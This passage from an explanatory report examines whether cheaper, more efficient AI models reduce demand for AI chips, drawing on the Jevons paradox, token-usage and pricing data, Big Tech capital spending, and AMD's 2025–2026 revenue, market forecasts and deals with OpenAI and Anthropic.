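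Su combined both arguments by June, when she described reasoning and agents as sources of demand. She differed from Huang mostly on which chips would be needed. She expected agents to need ordinary server processors as well as GPUs, both of which AMD sells. Morales repeated this in 2026 and added the small AI processors built into PCs, which AMD also sells.

### Saturation, cheaper chips and self-interest

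Most rebounds are too small to produce the Jevons paradox, according to an *Economist* article excerpted in The Living Library's *Tech tycoons have got the economics of AI wrong*. The article adds that the optimistic case is a bet on the level of demand. Cheaper AI leads to much more use if price is what holds customers back, but a hospital that avoids AI because it doesn't trust the answers won't start using it because the price per token falls.

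Epoch AI also considers the comparison with coal misleading, although it expected spending on AI compute to rise. More efficient use of water has often increased total consumption, while more efficient cars have mostly saved fuel. Computing has shown both outcomes. It became vastly cheaper after 1945, and spending on it grew to about 1 percent of GDP by 2000. Its cost kept falling after that, but spending shrank relative to the economy. Epoch AI suggests that the market had become saturated, much as a person with one phone gains little from a second. If the same happens to AI, halving the compute needed per task will roughly halve total compute use.

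Epoch AI expects AI to escape this because it could replace human labor. Wages make up about 60 percent of American GDP and computing hardware about 0.6 percent, so spending on hardware could grow a hundredfold if AI systems can do most people's jobs. The dispute over chips therefore depends largely on how capable AI will become. Epoch AI also notes that spending on AI compute grew more than a thousandfold in the past, even as the compute needed for a given result fell by about a factor of three each year. This shows that spending can rise as efficiency improves, but the elasticity can't be determined from it because the models were also getting better.

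By mid-2026 some large customers had begun restraining their use of tokens to control costs. Michigan Public's *AI tokens could become the kilowatt-hour of the AI age* (2026) names Uber and Amazon among them. A company with a fixed token budget has an elasticity of exactly one. It buys twice as many tokens when the price halves, so greater efficiency doesn't change its demand for compute. Data from the payments company Ramp, published by Fortune (2026) in September, are somewhat worse for chipmakers. The price American businesses paid per million tokens had fallen from $1.15 in March to 68 cents, yet the top 1 percent of spenders cut their spending per employee by nearly 10 percent in August. One month of data is too little to show whether demand is saturated or has only paused.

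Ramp also found that the most advanced models' share of usage fell from 53 to 45 percent between early August and September. If customers find smaller models good enough, more work can run on cheaper chips, a cloud company's own ASICs or a PC. Total compute could then grow while sales of expensive data center GPUs fall.

Meeting strong demand for compute takes electricity and money. Morales said that meeting demand in 2030 would take about 700 gigawatts, more than twice present capacity, and that each gigawatt requires about $25 billion in facilities. On those figures, the additional facilities would cost at least $8.75 trillion, over 13 times the $650 billion in capital expenditure that Chen gives for 2026. Companies may want that much compute at a low price, but there may not be enough money to build it.

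The people who invoked Jevons also had large financial stakes in the debate. Digitopoly notes that Microsoft had put tens of billions of dollars into AI infrastructure and that Nadella wanted the news interpreted in his company's favor. Su, Huang and Fouquet all lead companies that depend on chip sales. Their interest is a reason to check the argument, though Epoch AI, which does not sell chips, reached a similar conclusion.

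The Kent Clark Center doubts that demand will respond strongly enough. Even if it does, the Center adds, investors have valued technology companies on the expectation that they will earn something like monopoly profits from AI, and DeepSeek suggested a much more competitive market. Chipmakers face a similar risk. If customers press for lower prices or design their own chips, AMD could sell more processors in a growing market and still earn less than its investors expect.

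## What happened to demand from 2025 to December 2026

The largest buyers of AI chips raised their spending after DeepSeek. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, adds up the capital expenditure of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta, much of which goes to data centers and the chips in them. The four companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier. For all of 2026 they expect to spend nearly three times the roughly $250 billion they spent in 2024, the last year before the sell-off.

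| Company | Forecast for 2026, as of October | Change since January |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | +$20 billion |
| Google | $195–205 billion | +$20 billion |
| Microsoft | $170 billion | about +$30 billion |
| Meta | $135–145 billion | +$15 billion |
| **Total** | **$720–740 billion** | **about +$85 billion** |

The changes are calculated from the midpoints of the ranges, and Microsoft's January figure was an estimate. Microsoft lowered its forecast by $5 billion in October only because other companies were late delivering data center capacity, so the cut is not a sign of weaker demand.

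These figures contradict the simplest fear of January 2025, that a tenfold gain in efficiency would cut the industry's need for chips to about a tenth. Spending is an imperfect measure of compute because it also covers buildings and power equipment, and memory has become more expensive. But newer chips do more work per dollar, so compute has probably grown faster than spending. A larger problem with using capital expenditure to measure demand is that it reflects what companies expect to need. Token counts measure actual use more closely.

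### Tokens and prices

At its Advancing AI event in July 2026, AMD (2026) said monthly token use had grown 158-fold over two years, or by a factor of about 12.6 a year. Total compute for inference would have stayed level only if compute per token had fallen by that factor each year.

Whether compute per token fell that fast depends on which models one compares. Morales, AMD's strategy chief, had put the fall in model costs at roughly tenfold a year, which is a hundredfold over two years. If all of that came from lower compute per token, 158 times as many tokens would need about 58 percent more compute. But Demirer and colleagues found that the price of a GPT-4-level model fell about a thousandfold in two years. Under that assumption, the same growth in tokens would need 84 percent less compute. Both calculations are rough, because prices also fall when chips improve or sellers accept less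 profit, and the periods only partly overlap.

Despite that fall, the average price customers paid per token dropped little in 2025, because customers moved to better models. Ramp's data suggest that this may have begun to change in 2026, as American businesses shifted some work to less advanced models.

Small models have become good enough for more tasks. AMD compared Qwen 3.5, a 9-billion-parameter model from March 2026, with GPT-OSS, OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter open-weight model from August 2025. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, the smaller model scored 81.7 and the larger one 80.1. The smaller model mainly saves memory, because GPT-OSS is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 5 billion of its parameters for each token. But models often can't run on a PC because they need too much memory, so smaller models that perform as well can move work out of data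 centers.

Demand for training compute has not shrunk either. AMD's slides show the compute used to train leading models growing fivefold a year since 2020. Su estimated in July that about 60 percent of the world's AI compute in 2026 would serve inference, which leaves a large share for training. Labs seem to have used more efficient methods to train better models rather than to buy fewer chips.

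### AMD's revenue

The table shows AMD's quarterly data center revenue, which includes server processors as well as AI GPUs, and its year-over-year growth.

| Quarter | Data center revenue | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $3.9 billion | 69% |
| Third quarter of 2025 | $4.3 billion | 22% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | $5.4 billion | 39% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | about $6.7 billion | over 100% |
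| Third quarter of 2026 | $8.5 billion | 97% |

Export controls, rather than more efficient AI models, account for part of the weakness in 2025. AMD took an $800 million charge in the second quarter, mostly for inventory of the MI308, a GPU made for China that new American rules had stopped it from selling there. It sold none in China in the third quarter. In the fourth, it sold about $390 million worth there and reversed about $360 million of the charge. Without those sales, data center revenue would have grown by about 30 percent that quarter instead of 39 percent.

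AMD's latest results, published on 3 November 2026, look like a clear success for Su's forecast, although AI GPUs were not the fastest-growing part of its data center business. 凤凰网's *AMD第三季度营收133.8亿美元同比增45%，数据中心营收增97%* (2026) gives data center revenue as $8.546 billion, up 27 percent from the previous quarter. Su told analysts that server sales to cloud companies and to other businesses had both more than doubled, according to Kovar's *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* (2026). Since the whole segment grew by 97 percent, GPU revenue must have grown more slowly than that. AMD expected its data center AI revenue to overtake its server processor revenue only in the fourth quarter, according to 东方财富网's *AI算力爆发！AMD财报会* (2026), so GPUs brought in at most about half of the $8.5 billion.

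This fits what Su had said in June 2025 about agents needing ordinary processors as well as GPUs. On the November call she cited Muse, Meta's personal agent, which more than 10 million people activated in its first six weeks. Wheatley (2026), in *AMD beats expectations as agentic AI sparks its data center revenue growth*, also credits agents with reviving demand for server processors. AMD has therefore gained from the growth of AI without taking much of the GPU market from Nvidia. Its data center revenue grew only a little faster than the four big cloud companies' capital spending, which suggests that its sales have mostly grown in line with its customers' budgets.

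AMD forecast revenue of about $17 billion for the fourth quarter and growth of more than 80 percent in 2027. If it meets both forecasts, its yearly revenue will rise from about $52 billion in 2026 to at least $94 billion in 2027.

AMD's PC business is growing much more slowly, despite Su's hopes in 2025 for running AI on PCs. Its revenue rose 7 percent in the third quarter, and AMD is planning for industry-wide PC shipments to fall by a double-digit percentage in 2027. Su blamed higher prices for memory and other components. Data centers also need large amounts of memory, so the AI boom may be hurting AMD's PC business.

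### Demand above supply

In October 2026 Su traveled to Taiwan to meet suppliers, including TSMC, which makes AMD's most advanced chips. Wheatley reports that she said afterwards that AMD would substantially increase its supply in the coming year. On the November call, AMD's management acknowledged that demand exceeded supply. The company was trying to secure more silicon wafers, memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins several pieces of silicon into one chip.

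The shortage makes AMD's sales a poor test of how efficiency affects demand. In July AMD said that improved software had made its MI355X GPU 3.3 times as fast on average at running three open-weight models, including DeepSeek's R1. If customers responded by wanting a fifth fewer chips, AMD would still sell every chip it could get made, and the fall in demand would show up in its revenue only after the backlog of orders had cleared.

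### Three forecasts of AMD's market

AMD's headline forecast of its addressable market doubled twice between June 2025 and July 2026, but the three figures cover different products.

| Forecast made in | Size of market | Products included |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | over $500 billion in 2028 | AI accelerators (GPUs and ASICs) in data centers |
| November 2025 | over $1 trillion in 2030 | Accelerators, server processors and networking in data centers |
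| July 2026 | about $2 trillion in 2030 | Data center products, plus chips for PCs and for machines such as cars and robots |

CRN Asia's *AMD sees 'very clear path' to double-digit share* (2025) pointed out the difference between the first two forecasts. The July 2026 slides allow a fairer comparison because they also forecast the market for accelerators alone, which grows from about $200 billion in 2025 to about $1.4 trillion in 2030. Steady growth between those figures would put that market at about $640 billion in 2028. AMD has therefore raised its original forecast by less than 30 percent, rather than fourfold.

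The forecast for data centers in 2030 has risen more. In its July slides, AMD forecast about $1.6 trillion for accelerators and server processors together. Eight months earlier, its forecast was just over $1 trillion, and that figure also included networking. AMD now expects the market for server processors alone to grow from about $26 billion to $220 billion, mainly because of agents.

In November 2025 Su said of the $500 billion forecast for 2028 that AMD had been "probably closer to right than wrong". That was reasonable given how fast spending was growing, but 2028 is still two years away. The forecasts also cover all companies' sales, most of which are Nvidia's. AMD (2025) set a target of more than 80 percent annual growth in data center AI revenue over three to five years. The July slides imply the accelerator market will grow by a little under 50 percent a year, so AMD can meet its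 target only by winning a much larger share.

### The agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic

AMD's growth plans rely heavily on a few customers. In October 2025 OpenAI agreed to deploy enough AMD GPUs to draw up to 6 gigawatts of power. At Morales's figure of $25 billion per gigawatt for facilities, 6 gigawatts would cost about $150 billion. AMD gave OpenAI warrants to buy up to about 10 percent of the company at a set price. In July 2026 Su said deployment of the first gigawatt would begin in the second half of the year, as planned, and continue into 2027.

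The agreement with Anthropic covers up to 2 gigawatts of AMD chips, mainly the MI450 series, and the first gigawatt is due to start going into data centers in the first half of 2027. AMD has committed to invest $5 billion in cash in Anthropic. It also bought $1 billion of new shares in Meta, another large customer.

Both labs made these commitments long after DeepSeek had published its methods, which they could use themselves. They evidently still expect to need far more compute, which supports Su's view. But the commitments are for "up to" a stated amount, so the labs could order less, and AMD is helping to pay for its own sales. Warrants work like a discount if AMD's share price rises, and an investment gives the customer money it can spend on AMD's chips. It isn't clear how much these customers would have ordered at full price with their own money.

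An analyst asked on the November call whether customers would have the financing and land for the roughly 3 gigawatts of AMD systems planned for 2027. Su answered that AMD had "good visibility" into land, power and data center infrastructure, as Kovar quotes her, but did not mention financing. The Bank of England warned the same month that AI financing was "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", according to Reuters in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026).

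### Token budgets and cheaper models

On 23 July 2026, a journalist asked Su why AMD expected such fast growth even though companies were capping their token budgets, a new version of the DeepSeek question. 腾讯科技's *苏姿丰坚定“看多”AI算力* contains a Chinese translation of the session. Su admitted that market forecasts are unlikely to be exactly right. She said customers will keep optimizing, but people want to use AI more as it becomes more useful. In her view, companies that first adopted AI to cut costs increasingly use it to develop products and create value in other ways.

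In February 2025 Su argued that cheaper AI would reach more users. Her 2026 answer relies on AI becoming more useful. That is a stronger argument for AMD because it can hold even if customers respond only weakly to lower prices. But it also means that growth in demand for compute since 2025 is poor evidence for the Jevons paradox, because reasoning models and agents would have increased it even if DeepSeek had never published anything.

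The effects of usefulness and price are also hard to separate in principle. An agent that uses a hundred times as many tokens as a chatbot might have been too expensive for most customers at early 2025 prices. If so, efficiency caused part of the growth in demand that agents brought. Measuring that part would require knowing how many agents companies would have used at the old prices, which nobody has observed.

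At the July event, AMD itself showed customers how to spend less on AI. It presented a system that sends each query either to a small open-weight model on the customer's own servers or to a leading model in the cloud. In a test with 1,488 security queries, AMD estimated that this would cost 43 percent less than sending every query to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The estimate assumes that the system always picks the right model, so real savings would probably be smaller. AMD benefits when customers use the small models because they run on its chips, even if the industry as a whole needs less compute.

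Some American firms have switched to DeepSeek's models to save money. This does not necessarily reduce chip sales, since someone still has to run the models, and a firm may spend some of its savings on more tokens. The lower memory needs of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash could matter more for AMD, because they give customers less reason to pay for the large memories of AMD's GPUs. But a chip with spare memory can serve more users at once.

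DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in July 2026 that limited compute was holding China back. Few people have done more to reduce the compute that models need, yet he still wanted more. This supports Su's view of how AI labs behave, but export controls limit the chips that Chinese labs can buy, so their wanting more doesn't show how many they would buy in an open market.

### The fall in AI shares from October to December

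Investors became more worried about AI spending in the fall of 2026, although demand was strong. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, found strong demand for AI and "monstrous" spending in the late-October results of Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon. 金 (2026), in *AI绑架美股七姐妹*, reports that the shares of big spenders fell after the results while those of thriftier companies rose. In January 2025, the companies that lost value were mainly sellers of computing equipment, and some of the biggest buyers gained.

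The fall soon spread. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite dropped 5.5 percent, to about 12 percent below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). The main index of chip shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November, 24/7 Wall St. reported in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). The Nasdaq dropped again on 4 December, to slightly below its 5 November level.

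Reuters reported in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) that investors' main worries were whether companies could keep financing their AI spending, whether that spending would earn enough, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data center construction. Efficient models were not among the reported causes. Intel's shares had already fallen more than 30 percent in one day, but Wheatley attributes the fall to a weak forecast and doubts about whether Intel could meet demand. AMD's shares rose more than 5 percent in late trading after its results on 3 November, two days before the Nasdaq's steep drop.

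Efficient models could still have contributed indirectly to the worry about returns. If customers can get good enough answers from a cheap open-weight model, OpenAI and Anthropic can't charge as much for theirs, and they pay for chips with that revenue or with money from investors who expect it. AI use could then keep growing while the labs order fewer chips because they can't finance as many.
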